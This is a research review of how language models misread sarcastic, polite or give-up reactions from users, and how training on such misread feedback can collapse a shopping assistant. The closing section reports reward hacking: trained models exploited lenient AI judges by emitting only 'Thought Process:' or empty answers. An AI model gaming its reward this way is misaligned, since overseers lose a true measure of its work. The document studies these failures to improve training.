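Writers' labels record *intended* sarcasm, while outside annotators' labels record *perceived* sarcasm. The two can differ a lot. In *Sarcasm SIGN*, some of the people who restated #sarcasm tweets noticed nothing sarcastic in them. Intended sarcasm matters more for feedback, because it reflects what the user thought of the answer. The Riloff and SemEval collections probably leave out some of the subtlest sarcasm, since an annotator who missed it would have labelled the tweet as sincere.

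Writers' own labels also miss some sarcasm. Reddit users put "/s" after a comment to show that they don't mean it, and SARC contains 1.3 million comments marked this way. Gole and Miranskyy (2025) report in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* that unmarked sarcastic comments make up 2% of the collection. If that figure holds for all 533 million comments, users left about 10.7 million sarcastic ones unmarked, roughly eight times as many as they marked. A detector trained on "/s" would then learn from a small and unusual part of Reddit's sarcasm, written by people who worried that readers might take them literally.

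### Matching people on Reddit

The best-known comparison with people uses SARC comments about politics, half of them sarcastic, and includes the thread leading up to each comment. Gole and Miranskyy tested GPT and Llama models on 3,406 of these comments and compared them with earlier results:

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version), without fine-tuning | 0.70 |
| Counts of adjacent word pairs | 0.77 |
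| GPT-3 175B (2020), fine-tuned | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-13b (2023), fine-tuned | 0.83 |
| Five people, average | 0.83 |
| Five people, majority vote | 0.85 |

People got about one comment in six wrong, even when they could read the thread. Some intended sarcasm may be impossible to detect from the text.

Llama matched the average person, but it probably doesn't understand sarcasm as well as a person does. A program that only counted pairs of adjacent words beat GPT-4, which suggests that sarcastic comments in this forum reuse the same phrases. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples lets a model learn those phrases too. Knowing them would help less in interpreting "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" after a chatbot has deleted the dates from a plan.

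Zhang and colleagues also concluded that fine-tuned models do better than prompted ones. Across their six collections, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 averaged 64.5% with no examples in the prompt and 67.5% with two. RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that they fine-tuned for the task, averaged about 72.5%.

That comparison may be unfair to GPT-4. On the 299 tweets above, its F1 of 52.3% covers only the sarcastic class, whereas RoBERTa's published scores make sense only as averages over both classes. Averaged the same way, GPT-4's score would be about 69.5%, ahead of RoBERTa's 63.5%. Accuracy is easier to compare, and it gives a mixed result:

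| Collection | GPT-4 Turbo, two examples | RoBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Online debates, first version (IAC-V1) | 73.3% | 70.1% |
| Online debates, second version (IAC-V2) | 74.5% | 80.7% |
| iSarcasmEval | 79.3% | 78.9% |

IBM's *AI understands you?* describes a 2025 study from Tianjin University in which the F1 scores of more than a dozen language models rarely exceeded 65%. The study is probably a later version of *SarcasmBench*, which has the same lead researcher, so the 65% figure may have the same problem. Either way, the models tested are now several generations old.

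### Does reasoning step by step help?

Having a model go through the clues to sarcasm before answering, such as a clash between the words and the facts, has helped some models and hurt others. Zhang and colleagues got better results from a couple of labelled examples than from step-by-step reasoning, and suggest that people recognise sarcasm by intuition, not by logical steps. GPT-4's average F1 fell from 67.5% with two examples to 63.4% with six.

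*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) compares a plain prompt for GPT-4.1-mini with three structured ones, such as having it look for contradictions one at a time. The model's average accuracy across three datasets was 73.1% with the plain prompt and between 70.2% and 72.2% with the structured ones.

Results differed on the Romanian satire test, a closely related task. Step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4.1 mini's macro-F1 from 50.4% to 59.8% on the checked sentences, but Gemma 4 31B gained only about a point. The score of RoLlama, a small model adapted to Romanian, fell from 54.8% to 46.9%, and Smădu and colleagues found that it often misclassified everyday slang as satire in its reasoning. Models such as GPT-5 already reason before they answer, so such prompting probably matters less for them.

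Giving a model missing background information may help it detect sarcasm more than telling it which steps to follow. *The Register Gap* (2026) cites work in which retrieving such information improved macro-F1 by up to 9.87%. Frank Reply, a German company that builds voice assistants, instructs its models to use Grice's maxims to check whether the words fit the situation. Frank Reply has no performance figures yet, according to IBM.

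### How a system took "A truly charming publication" literally

Inoshita and Mizuno also built a system of several language-model agents, all running on GPT-4.1-mini. One agent scores the literal wording from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). Another generates a situation in which somebody might make the remark, and a third scores how most people would judge that situation, on the same scale. The system subtracts one score from the other to measure the mismatch between wording and situation. A separate agent estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the remark fits a sarcastic intention. A simple statistical formula then converts these numbers into a probability of sarcasm.

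The system misclassified this sarcastic remark from its test data: "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." Its scores were:

| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal wording | 0.80 |
| Normal judgment of the situation | 0.80 |
| Mismatch | 0 |
| Sarcastic intention | 0.10 |

The system found no mismatch between the praise and the situation, and little sign of sarcastic intention, so it wrongly classified the remark as sincere. The error arose because it didn't have the publication and had to infer what it was like from the remark, and warm praise suggests a pleasant publication. Comparing the praise with a situation inferred from that praise was unlikely to reveal a mismatch.

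If the system had read the publication, found it full of insults and scored the situation at −0.8, the mismatch would have been 1.6. A system that reads feedback can often make this check, because its log contains the answer the feedback refers to.

A mismatch between the wording and the situation isn't enough to identify sarcasm. One was positive and the other negative in 29% of the messages that the system got wrong and 25% of those it got right. Removing the intention score hurt the system's performance more than removing either measure of mismatch.

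The system averaged 75.0% accuracy, compared with 73.1% for GPT-4.1-mini alone, and took about 7.7 seconds per message instead of 0.9. The gain is small for tests of this size. On IAC-V1, which has only about 200 test comments, it amounts to roughly four more correct answers.

### Varieties of English and mixed languages

A detector that works for one group of users may work badly for another, even when both write in the same language. IBM reports on BESSTIE, a collection of Google reviews and Reddit posts in British, Australian and Indian English. Aditya Joshi, one of the collection's creators, found that leading language models did considerably worse on Indian English than on the other two.

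Some signs of sarcasm exist only in particular communities. According to *The Register Gap*, switching from Standard English into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm in Nigeria. Detectors trained on American tweets would have had little chance to learn this. A reader could also make the opposite mistake and treat every switch into Pidgin as sarcastic, when many speakers use it sincerely.

Smădu and colleagues observed something similar when they mixed other languages into Romanian. The older model Gemma 3 27B already labelled 76% of factual sentences as satire, and this rose to 98% when they replaced random words with translations. GPT-5 mini's rate stayed between 26% and 30% whichever way they mixed the languages. Random replacement produces sentences that no bilingual person would write, so the 98% overstates the problem for real users. But if a sarcasm detector were even slightly more likely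 to flag mixed-language text, it would discard more sincere thanks from bilingual users than from others, and the model learning from that feedback would learn less about what those users like.

### Sarcasm in speech

A voice assistant that converts speech to text before interpreting it loses vocal cues, such as slower speech or a change of pitch.

Spoken sarcasm is harder to collect than written sarcasm. The MUStARD dataset began with more than 6,000 clips from television comedies such as *Friends*, but most contained no sarcasm, so it was cut to 690 clips, half sarcastic and half sincere. MUStARD++ later expanded it to 1,202 clips. Actors performing a script may exaggerate their sarcasm, and the recordings include audience laughter, which can reveal the sarcasm.

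PodSarc avoids both problems by using unscripted talk from a podcast. GPT-4o and Llama 3 labeled the material first. IBM reports that their labels differed more than a quarter of the time, and that GPT-4o tended to miss sarcasm while Llama 3 tended to label too much speech as sarcastic. A human annotator then settled the disagreements, but this would not have caught mistakes that both models made, so some errors may remain in the labels.

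*SarcasmMiner* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Omni-30B (2025), given sound and video, correctly classified 67.0% of MUStARD++ clips without task-specific training. Half the clips are sarcastic, so guessing would give 50%. The older and smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 59.8%, and training it for the task raised this to 70.2%.

Hearing the voice doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, gave the two Qwen models transcripts with and without the recordings, using MUStARD++ and a set of Chinese stand-up comedy. The changes below are for Qwen3-Omni, as a percentage of all clips:

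| Effect of adding the voice | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic clips missed | −7.5 | −9.7 |
| Sincere clips flagged | +9.8 | +8.6 |
| Total errors | +2.3 | −1.1 |

In English, the model made more errors in total with the recordings, even though its F1 rose by 2.7 points. This can happen because F1 doesn't count sincere clips that the model correctly leaves unflagged.

Chen and colleagues traced the models' false alarms to a stereotype that sarcasm has high pitch and irregular pauses. But the sarcastic speakers in the English clips had lower pitch on average. When the researchers altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere clips, the models flagged up to 60% of them as sarcastic. The same alterations also caused errors in Gemini 3 Flash Preview, so the problem isn't specific to Qwen. Such a model could therefore mistake an excited user's high-pitched "That's brilliant!" for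 sarcasm.

*What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) also found that a model and human listeners responded differently to changes in a synthetic voice. The listeners heard the speech without context, and many weren't native English speakers, so this is weaker evidence of how people interpret sarcasm in conversation.

Researchers at the University of Groningen reached an F1 score of 81% with a system that combines text and sound. One of them, Xiyuan Gao, told IBM that no single F1 score shows that a detector is ready for use, and that how it handles different speaking styles and uncertainty also matters. IBM also describes a consultancy that looked for a sarcasm detector, without success, while designing a telephone support system for a Scottish company, whose planners had warned that Scots were very sarcastic.

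### Why balanced tests flatter detectors

Researchers often make half of a test set sarcastic so that it contains enough examples. Real conversations contain far less sarcasm, and this changes what an alarm means. Take a detector with 83% sensitivity and 83% *specificity*, which is the share of sincere messages that it correctly leaves unflagged. On a balanced test it would match the average person on SARC. If a share π of messages is sarcastic, its precision is

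precision = 0.83π / [0.83π + 0.17(1 − π)]

The table shows the result for 10,000 messages.

| Share of messages that are sarcastic | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,150 | 850 | 83% |
| 10% | 830 | 1,530 | 35% |
| 1% | 83 | 1,683 | 5% |
| 0.24% | 20 | 1,696 | 1% |

When 1% of messages are sarcastic, only about one in twenty of the messages the detector flags is sarcastic. Its error rates are the same as before, but there are now 99 sincere messages it could wrongly flag for every sarcastic one. For half of the flagged messages to be sarcastic, its specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 99.2%.

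Nobody knows which row of the table applies to chatbots. The bottom row uses the share of Reddit comments marked "/s", and including the estimated number of unmarked sarcastic comments would raise Reddit's share to about 2%. GPT-4's result on the 299 tweets shows a milder form of the same effect in a real test. About 13% of those tweets were sarcastic, and GPT-4's precision was 37%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would have been about 80% if half the tweets had been sarcastic.

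A developer could avoid many false alarms by running the detector only on apparent praise, where misreading does the most damage. In the earlier example based on WildChat, 34 of every 134 apparent praises were false. The same detector would flag 28 of those 34, along with 17 of the 100 sincere ones. Discarding every flagged message would leave 83 sincere praises and 6 false ones, which cuts the false share from 25% to about 7%. Most of the flags would be correct, but the developer would lose about a sixth of the sincere praise.

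That result is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the detector performs as well on these 34 messages as on Reddit comments, but one model has already misclassified them, and a second may well miss the same clues. Some of the messages would also be polite thanks from users who had given up. Even a perfect sarcasm detector wouldn't flag those, because they aren't sarcastic.

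## How well do models read the reactions of people who use them?

Models recognise direct complaints fairly well, but they miss much of the feedback in real conversations and sometimes mistake sarcastic or polite complaints for approval. Most published scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Few studies include the users' own opinions for comparison, so many scores measure only how often a model agrees with an outside annotator or another model.

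Reading a user's reaction means deciding whether a message contains an opinion of one of the assistant's answers, which answer it concerns, and whether it is favourable. Detecting sarcasm is a different task. If a user pastes in a sarcastic email from a colleague and asks for help with a reply, a sarcasm detector should flag the message, but a system that learns from feedback should ignore it, because it contains no opinion of the assistant's last answer.

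### Finding feedback in a conversation

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini (2024) in two settings. In the easier one, the model was given a request, an answer and a follow-up that always contained feedback. In the harder one, it had to label every follow-up in a whole conversation.

| | Feedback in every follow-up | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: feedback or none | 81.1% | 41.6% |
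| Accuracy: praise, complaint or none | 60.2% | 55.4% |
| Precision in finding feedback | 100% | 61.1% |
| Recall in finding feedback | 69.2% | 35.9% |

The 81.1% is less impressive than it looks, since a program that always answered "feedback" would have scored 100%. On whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini missed nearly two thirds of the feedback. Complaints, which here include rephrased requests and clarifying questions, are so common in the data that answering "complaint" every time would probably have scored higher than 55.4%.

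These figures are best treated as approximate. The 41.6% and the 55.4% can't come from the same set of answers, because merging praise and complaints into one class can only turn wrong answers into right ones. The prompt also made a large difference. On the three-way task in whole conversations, the same model scored 30.1% with an earlier prompt by Don-Yehiya and colleagues and 55.4% with a new prompt that included examples.

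People did much better. Two of the researchers separately labelled about 54 conversations. Their kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback, 0.74 for the three-way task and 0.60 for the detailed categories. Kappa isn't directly comparable with accuracy, but if both researchers found feedback in 83% of the follow-ups, the overall share in the labelled data, a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed on about 91% of them.

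Peng and colleagues used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b (2025), to label the reactions for WildReward. After reading 200 of its labels, they called its accuracy on praise and complaints "high", but gave no error rate. Only 1% of the messages it sorted were positive, so a random 200 would contain about two, far too few to show how often messages it labeled as praise were disguised complaints.

They later checked 100 of the finished labels and found "little noise". About 29% of the labels were positive, so this sample would have included about 29 positive labels. Even if all 29 were correct, the true error rate among positive labels could be as high as 10%.

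The labelling instructions also let gpt-oss-120b judge the assistant's answer when a user's message was unclear, and record a good answer as positive engagement or a poor one as a rejection. This might correct some misreadings, but the label is then the model's opinion of the answer, which may not match the user's.

### Estimating how satisfied users are

Some researchers try to estimate satisfaction from a whole conversation. In *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called SPUR. A language model uses conversations with known satisfaction labels to write a list of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, then scores new conversations against the list. Lin and colleagues report that SPUR is more accurate than earlier methods. It also lets developers see what produced a score,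 so they could, for example, look more closely at conversations that scored well only because the user said thank you.

SPUR originally chose only between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) tested it on three public sets of conversations with "neutral" as a third option, and all but one of SPUR's twelve scores fell between 32% and 57%. The comparison may be unfair to SPUR, because the researchers were promoting a rival method and added the neutral option themselves, by treating SPUR's ratings near zero as neutral. Still, any system that learns from chat logs needs a neutral option, since most follow-ups contain no clear opinion.

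Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against human ones on 50 conversations:

| GPT-4's task | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find satisfaction | 91.7% | about 73% | about 73% |
| Find dissatisfaction | not given here | 83.3% | 48.4% |

GPT-4 made many errors despite its 91.7% accuracy. That figure, the precision and the recall together imply that only about 15% of the cases showed satisfaction, so a program that never found any would have been about 85% accurate. GPT-4 was wrong more than a quarter of the time when it reported satisfaction, and it missed more than half of the dissatisfaction.

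Nam and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) had similar trouble with praise in messages to Google's coding assistant. They sampled 50 messages from each sentiment class the model had assigned, and two of the researchers labelled them in context, with a kappa of 0.72. The model's label matched the final human label for 85% of negative messages, 75% of neutral ones and 69% of positive ones. If those percentages refer to the classes Gemini assigned, the human labels contradicted nearly a third of its positive labels.

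The neutral figure may matter even more, because neutral messages outnumbered the rest by about nine to one. If a quarter of them did contain an opinion, Gemini missed more than twice as many opinions as it found. It had also tended to classify pasted error messages as negative, so the researchers separated the developer's words from the error log and classified only those words.

### Comparing labels with users' own ratings

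Outside annotators can also misread users, so the most informative tests use ratings from the users themselves. Nam and colleagues had only 32 messages with both a thumbs rating and a positive or negative label from Gemini. The ratings and labels were related more closely than chance would explain, but the sample is too small to give a useful error rate.

Saito and colleagues used data in which ChatGPT users had marked the answers that dissatisfied them. They scored each dissatisfaction detector by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision of its warnings averaged over strict and lenient settings. Random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 (2025) scored 25.9% when given only the user's message and 19.9% when also given the assistant's answer. BERT-small, a much smaller and older model, scored highest at 33.2%. The researchers had trained it on part of the data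 and also gave it the user's previous message.

BERT-small may have led because it learned which topics or conversations tended to go badly, rather than because it was better at interpreting reactions. It scored 32.0% from the assistant's answer alone. Messages from the same conversation could also appear in both the training and test data, which would have made this easier to learn.

GPT-5.1 may have done worse when given the answer because it took changes of topic as signs of dissatisfaction. In one case, a user received an explanation about searching a server and then sent an unrelated line of code. When the GPT models were given the explanation too, they wrongly classified the user as dissatisfied.

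Some of the messages would mislead people too. One user marked a list of ten unusual uses for a brick as dissatisfying but replied "5 more", which reads as if they were enjoying the list. In a smaller set of Japanese conversations, a user told the assistant that it had the wrong television broadcast but didn't mark its answer as dissatisfying. Even a skilled reader couldn't reliably infer these ratings from the text, so the low scores reflect missing evidence as well as poor reading.

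A system could instead ignore the user's reaction and judge the answer itself. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, using 6,474 answers that 90 Chinese users had rated from 1 to 5. They counted a rating of 3 or below as dissatisfied. General-purpose AI judges had F1 scores of only 0.17 to 0.30 for identifying answers that left users dissatisfied. A judge given a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences reached 0.37.

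Users' rating habits explained part of the difference. Reusing a score from the same user's history predicted the ratings better than any of the general-purpose judges did, with a correlation of 0.33 against at most 0.21. An AI judge can notice that a project plan has no dates, but many unsatisfying answers have no fault that is obvious to someone who doesn't know the user.

### Frustration in a booking system

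Products sometimes need to detect an unhappy user during a conversation, for example to transfer them to a person. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) tested frustration detectors on 555 conversations from their company's appointment-booking system. Three in-house experts judged the user to be frustrated in about a third of them.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
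|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule already in use | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment model, user's last message | 51% | 58% |
| GPT-4o (2024), full conversation, no examples | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, full conversation, two examples | 92% | 66% |

The keyword rule looked for swearing, insults and openly negative words. It raised no false alarms but missed 99% of the frustrated users.

Most users expressed frustration without using words for it. Their messages averaged about three words, and they often repeated themselves. In one example, a user can come only after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system overlooks this and offers the next free slot. The user might just reply "no", and only the earlier conversation would show why that is a complaint.

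GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 0.67 with only the last message to 0.86 with the full conversation. The sentiment model's score fell from 0.65 to 0.34, partly because it mistook the system's apologies for signs of negative feeling. Many of the false alarms came from long negotiations, where a user may calmly reject one proposed time after another.

Context probably helped here and not in the ChatGPT study because experts labeled these conversations, while ChatGPT users labeled their own. The experts based their labels on what was visible in the conversation, so the evidence for each label had to be there. A ChatGPT user could mark an answer as dissatisfying for a reason that never appeared in the text. Still, the experts' labels weren't clear-cut, with a kappa of only 0.48 before they settled their disagreements.

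### Sarcasm, politeness and settling

These studies don't give separate error rates for sarcasm or polite complaints. Kongsilp measured them in November 2026 while building the shopping assistant's reader. Real conversations contained few hard cases, so Kongsilp had the open model Qwen3-32B (2025) write 6,506 reactions of nine known kinds. The same model then labelled each one as approval, disapproval or unclear. Its instructions were not to treat sarcasm, settling or thanks for trying as clear verdicts.

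| Kind of reaction | Intended label | Labelled as approval |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on the result | Approval | 99% |
| Plain acceptance | Approval | 84% |
| Firm rejection | Disapproval | 0% |
| "Not my style" | Disapproval | 16% |
| Politely unhappy | Disapproval | About half |
| Sarcastic | Unclear | 51% |
| Settling | Unclear | About a quarter |
| Warm thanks for trying | Unclear | 16% |

Qwen3-32B never took a firm rejection for approval, but it did so with about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy messages.

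However, Qwen3-32B may not always have written what Kongsilp asked for. If it was asked for sarcasm and wrote "That's wonderful, thank you!", approval would be a reasonable label, and the fault would lie in the writing. Suppose a share f of the supposedly sarcastic messages came out sincere, and the model labelled all of those as approval. Its error rate on the genuinely sarcastic ones would then be

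(0.51 − f) / (1 − f)

If 20% of the messages were sincere, the error rate would be 39%. It would be 18% if 40% were sincere, and zero if 51% were. People would need to check the messages to find out which figure is closest.

Real users could also be harder to read than the test suggests, because a model may recognise the kind of exaggeration it uses in its own sarcasm more easily than a stranger's terse remark. The test gives good reason to suspect a serious problem, but 51% isn't a reliable estimate of how often Qwen3-32B misreads real sarcasm.

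Kongsilp concludes that using a larger model isn't enough to prevent misread user reactions. One 32-billion-parameter model from 2025 is thin evidence for that, although several 2026 models also mistook mockery for kindness in the tests of Chinese social media comments.

### How a good average hides these errors

Qwen3-32B agreed with the existing labels about approval or disapproval 81% of the time on the real conversations that Peng and colleagues collected, and 85% of the time on those that Shi and colleagues collected. Models had also produced most of those labels, so the scores partly measure how often models agree with each other. The model might misread half of all sarcasm, and these scores would not reveal it.

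Kongsilp's first small reader shows that an average can be misleading. Kongsilp trained it on Peng and colleagues' labels and tested it on other reactions from the same collection. When it gave a verdict, it was right 94% of the time, and its false accept rate was 2.9%. Yet it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with over 90% confidence. The collection contained few reactions like this, so they hardly affected the score. If the original labels treated any of them as praise, the test would have counted the same mistake as correct.

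Suppose 1,000 reactions contain an opinion, and 40 of them are complaints expressed through sarcasm or false politeness. A model that correctly interprets 95% of the direct reactions and half of these indirect complaints is 93.2% accurate overall. Its accuracy would be 91.2% if it misread every indirect complaint and 95.2% if it read them all correctly, a difference of only four points that a developer could easily overlook.

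### What a good test set would contain

A good test would report the false accept rate separately for each kind of reaction. Measuring a rate near 50% to within 10 points takes about 100 examples. If 17% of follow-ups come from dissatisfied users and 2% of those users word their complaint as praise, a random sample would need about 29,000 follow-ups to include 100 such complaints. Researchers would have to search for these reactions deliberately. They would also need a separate random sample, with neutral messages at their natural frequency, to measure how often a reader finds opinions in messages that express none.

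The correct labels should come from users who have a real task to finish, rate each answer privately and later explain their replies. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues compared their booking data with a well-known research collection and found that real users repeated themselves about four times as often (8% of messages against 2.1%) and were less patient with mistakes. Real users also often asked for a human, which participants in the research collection almost never did.

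The test also needs plenty of conversations in which the assistant fails. *CAUSE* (2024) points out that satisfied users dominate the usual collections of task-oriented conversations, so a good score on them doesn't show that a method can recognise dissatisfaction. The paper used language models to write alternative versions of conversations to balance the data. The same approach could produce matched pairs in which the user says "Brilliant, exactly what I needed" after a correct project plan in one version and after a plan without dates in the other. A model that gives both reactions the same label isn't taking the assistant's answer into account. People would have to check these pairs, for the same reason they would have to check Qwen3-32B's sarcasm.

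Finally, the examples should cover several languages and kinds of task. Saito and colleagues found that comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some detectors in English but generally didn't in Polish or Japanese, though those samples were small. Kongsilp repeatedly trained a later version of the reader with one kind of task left out, then tested it on that kind. It mistook between 0.5% and 8.1% of the complaints for approval, depending on the task. The highest rate was for booking and ordering, the task most like the shopping the reader was meant for.

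## What happens to a model that trains on misread reactions?

A small model can lose nearly all its skill after one night of training on misread reactions. Other models have kept improving when up to 30% of their rewards were wrong, as long as the errors were random. The clearest evidence of harm comes from Kongsilp's shopping experiments, in which the system interpreting users' reactions counted polite thanks as approval. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on misread sarcasm.

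### A shopping assistant that learns overnight

Kongsilp used a small version of WebShop, a simulated online shop, with 1,000 products. The assistant was Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It received a request, such as men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and had 15 steps to search, browse and buy. WebShop scored each purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the request.

Each day, the assistant attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted to its attempts, and a judge chose which attempts were worth learning from. Each night, Kongsilp fine-tuned the assistant on the chosen attempts, changing only a small set of added parameters. On most mornings, Kongsilp tested the assistant on 50 tasks it never trained on and scored it from 0 to 100. The experiment had 115 runs, usually with 14 days per run and five runs per judge.

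The first experiment compared these judges:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop score of at least 0.5 | 63 |
| User's stated verdict | The verdict the simulated user meant to give | 42 |
| The assistant | Its own review of the attempt | 27 |
| The assistant, with the user's words | Its own review plus the reaction | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

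When success was judged by the true outcome, scores rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. In one such run, which lasted a year, the score never fell below 55 after the second week.

The stated verdict shows how well a reader could do if it never misread anyone. It accepted at most seven attempts per run in two weeks, and none were failures. Three runs reached 54–61, but the other two stayed at 14–19. These users praised only perfect purchases, so the assistant had little to learn from even when every reaction was read correctly.

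Self-judging worked at first. The assistant averaged 55 on day 7, but that average fell by more than half by day 14. Letting it see the user's words didn't help. When Kongsilp extended this second kind of run to a year, the average peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, with three of the five runs at zero. The average fell in the second week with all four designs for the added parameters, so the decline probably wasn't specific to one design.

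In the self-judging runs, 17–47% of the accepted attempts that the assistant learned from were failures. That may explain the decline, but across these runs a higher share of failures was only weakly associated with a lower score. The comparison with the true outcome is also imperfect, because under every other judge the assistant retried rejected attempts and trained on preference pairs made from the successful retries. Some of the gap may come from that extra training.

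### When polite thanks counted as success

Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate reader that stayed fixed throughout each run. It saw the user's request and reaction but not what the assistant had bought. With the first version of this reader, scores averaged 40 on day 14, and four of the five runs ended between 34 and 59 without the late decline that occurred when the assistant did its own judging.

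This was the reader that misread warm thanks for trying as full praise. The mistake did no visible harm here because the simulated users reacted plainly, with one fixed kind of sentence for each outcome, or stayed silent. The result is therefore weak evidence that the reader would correctly interpret real people's reactions.

For the next experiment, Kongsilp made the users more realistic. If the assistant bought nothing, a user typically gave up 50% of the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the messages to suit personalities such as "polite" or "blunt". Kongsilp also built a second version of the reader, using labels from the much larger Qwen3-32B. This version mistook 2.9% of complaints for approval on reactions set aside for testing, but it mistook 15.8% of the give-ups and polite complaints recorded from the new users.

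Of the five runs with this reader, two reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached by training on the true outcome. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each had trained on one to three cases where the user politely gave up and the reader counted it as a success.

One of these came from the user who wanted loafers. The assistant bought nothing, and the user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this reaction 100, its top score, with 92% confidence. It abstained only when its confidence was below 65%, so that rule couldn't catch confident mistakes like this one.

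### Why one bad lesson did so much damage

Kongsilp did 20 WebShop runs with some version of the reader, including a third version described in a later section. In seven runs, the model learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 0–3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and in that run the model never learned from anything.

A first night's training data contained at most six accepted attempts, so a single failure could make up most of it. The assistant could buy something in three or four steps, but an attempt that ended without a purchase usually used all 15. In the main experiment, every step counted as a separate training example, so with one purchase and one such failure, about four fifths of the examples would have come from the failure.

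Kongsilp tried to reduce this imbalance by giving each attempt the same total weight and training only after five new attempts had been accepted. Two of five runs still ended at 0–3, so length can't be the whole explanation.

The skill was easy to reverse. Before training, the assistant bought something on only 19% of exam tasks. After two weeks of training on the true outcome, it did so on 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before, so it had mostly learned to press "Buy Now". Training on a give-up taught it to keep browsing until it ran out of steps, and the collapsed runs bought something on 4% of tasks.

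An assistant that has stopped buying also has few successes to learn from, even if the reader makes no more mistakes. The equation that Rad and colleagues derived for reinforcement learning implies that, with accurate rewards, a model that succeeds on 4% of attempts improves about an eighth as fast as one that succeeds on 19%. Kongsilp's training method was different, but it also depended on finding successes to reinforce. Each time the assistant failed to buy, the user could also give up politely.

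A rough calculation shows how accurate the reader would have to be. If the assistant failed to buy on 81% of its 30 practice tasks and half of those users gave up, the first day would produce about 12 give-ups. If the reader misreads each one with probability a, its chance of misreading none is (1 − a)¹².

| Share of give-ups misread | Chance of a first night without a misreading |
|---|---|
| 15.8% | 13% |
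| 3% | 69% |
| 1% | 89% |

About three runs in ten would train on at least one misread give-up on the first night, even at the 3% error rate that Kongsilp set as a maximum. This estimate ignores differences between personalities and assumes that give-ups are no harder to read than polite complaints, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Kongsilp also compared the share of failures in each run's training examples with that run's score on day 14. Across 97 runs, the rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. Without the runs that used the true outcome, it was −0.61. Kongsilp warns that the correlation is partly circular, because an assistant that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first-night comparison is better evidence, since every run started from about the same level.

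### Would sarcasm do the same?

Kongsilp's users could praise, settle, complain politely or give up, but none were instructed to be sarcastic. Sarcastic praise might do a different kind of damage. Suppose the assistant buys hiking boots instead of loafers and the user replies, "Brilliant, exactly what I needed." A system that takes this literally would reinforce a bad purchase, but the attempt would still end with "Buy Now". Exam scores depended mostly on completing a purchase, so they might not fall even as the assistant learned to buy carelessly.

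The results are also limited because Kongsilp designed the shoppers and chose how often they gave up. Real shoppers might complain more, or leave without saying anything. Five runs per judge show that a collapse can happen, but are too few to estimate how often it would. A model learning a more complicated skill from thousands of users might lose only part of that skill, because one misread reaction would be a much smaller share of its training.

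### Random errors do less damage

Several teams have reversed training labels to see how much error a model can tolerate. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) swapped the better and worse answers in a share of preference pairs. Below 30% swapped, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20–30 points. Training still helped at 45%, but at 50%, where the labels were random, it made the model worse than no training.

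In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python problems. For a random share of the problems, they reversed the rewards for all the model's answers. Average performance stayed within 1 percentage point of normal training when they reversed rewards for up to 20% of problems, and within about 2 points at 30%. It fell substantially when they reversed 40% or more. The uncertainty is larger than the 1- and 2-point differences, so the results don't establish a safe error rate.

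Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so a problem with reversed rewards on one visit would usually get correct ones on the next. They didn't test errors that repeat on every visit, such as those of a reader that always takes a certain kind of sarcasm literally.

Their test with AI judges comes closer. A model predicted whether the Python programs would pass, instead of running them. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the assistant's true score rose from 0.49 to a peak of 0.70, then slipped to 0.65 while the judge's own scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it finished at 0.87, close to the 0.88 from running the programs. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct work, but the smaller one was less reliable when it predicted a pass. Each judge was used in only one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

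*Checking the Checkers* describes more extreme cases. In one, a judge gave credit to answers that only began as if they were about to reason, and 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

False accepts don't always spread like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that were naturally too lenient. Training didn't increase the share of wrongly accepted programs in any of three model families, even though close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The tests still separated good programs from bad ones on average, and the models apparently found no easy way to exploit the gaps.

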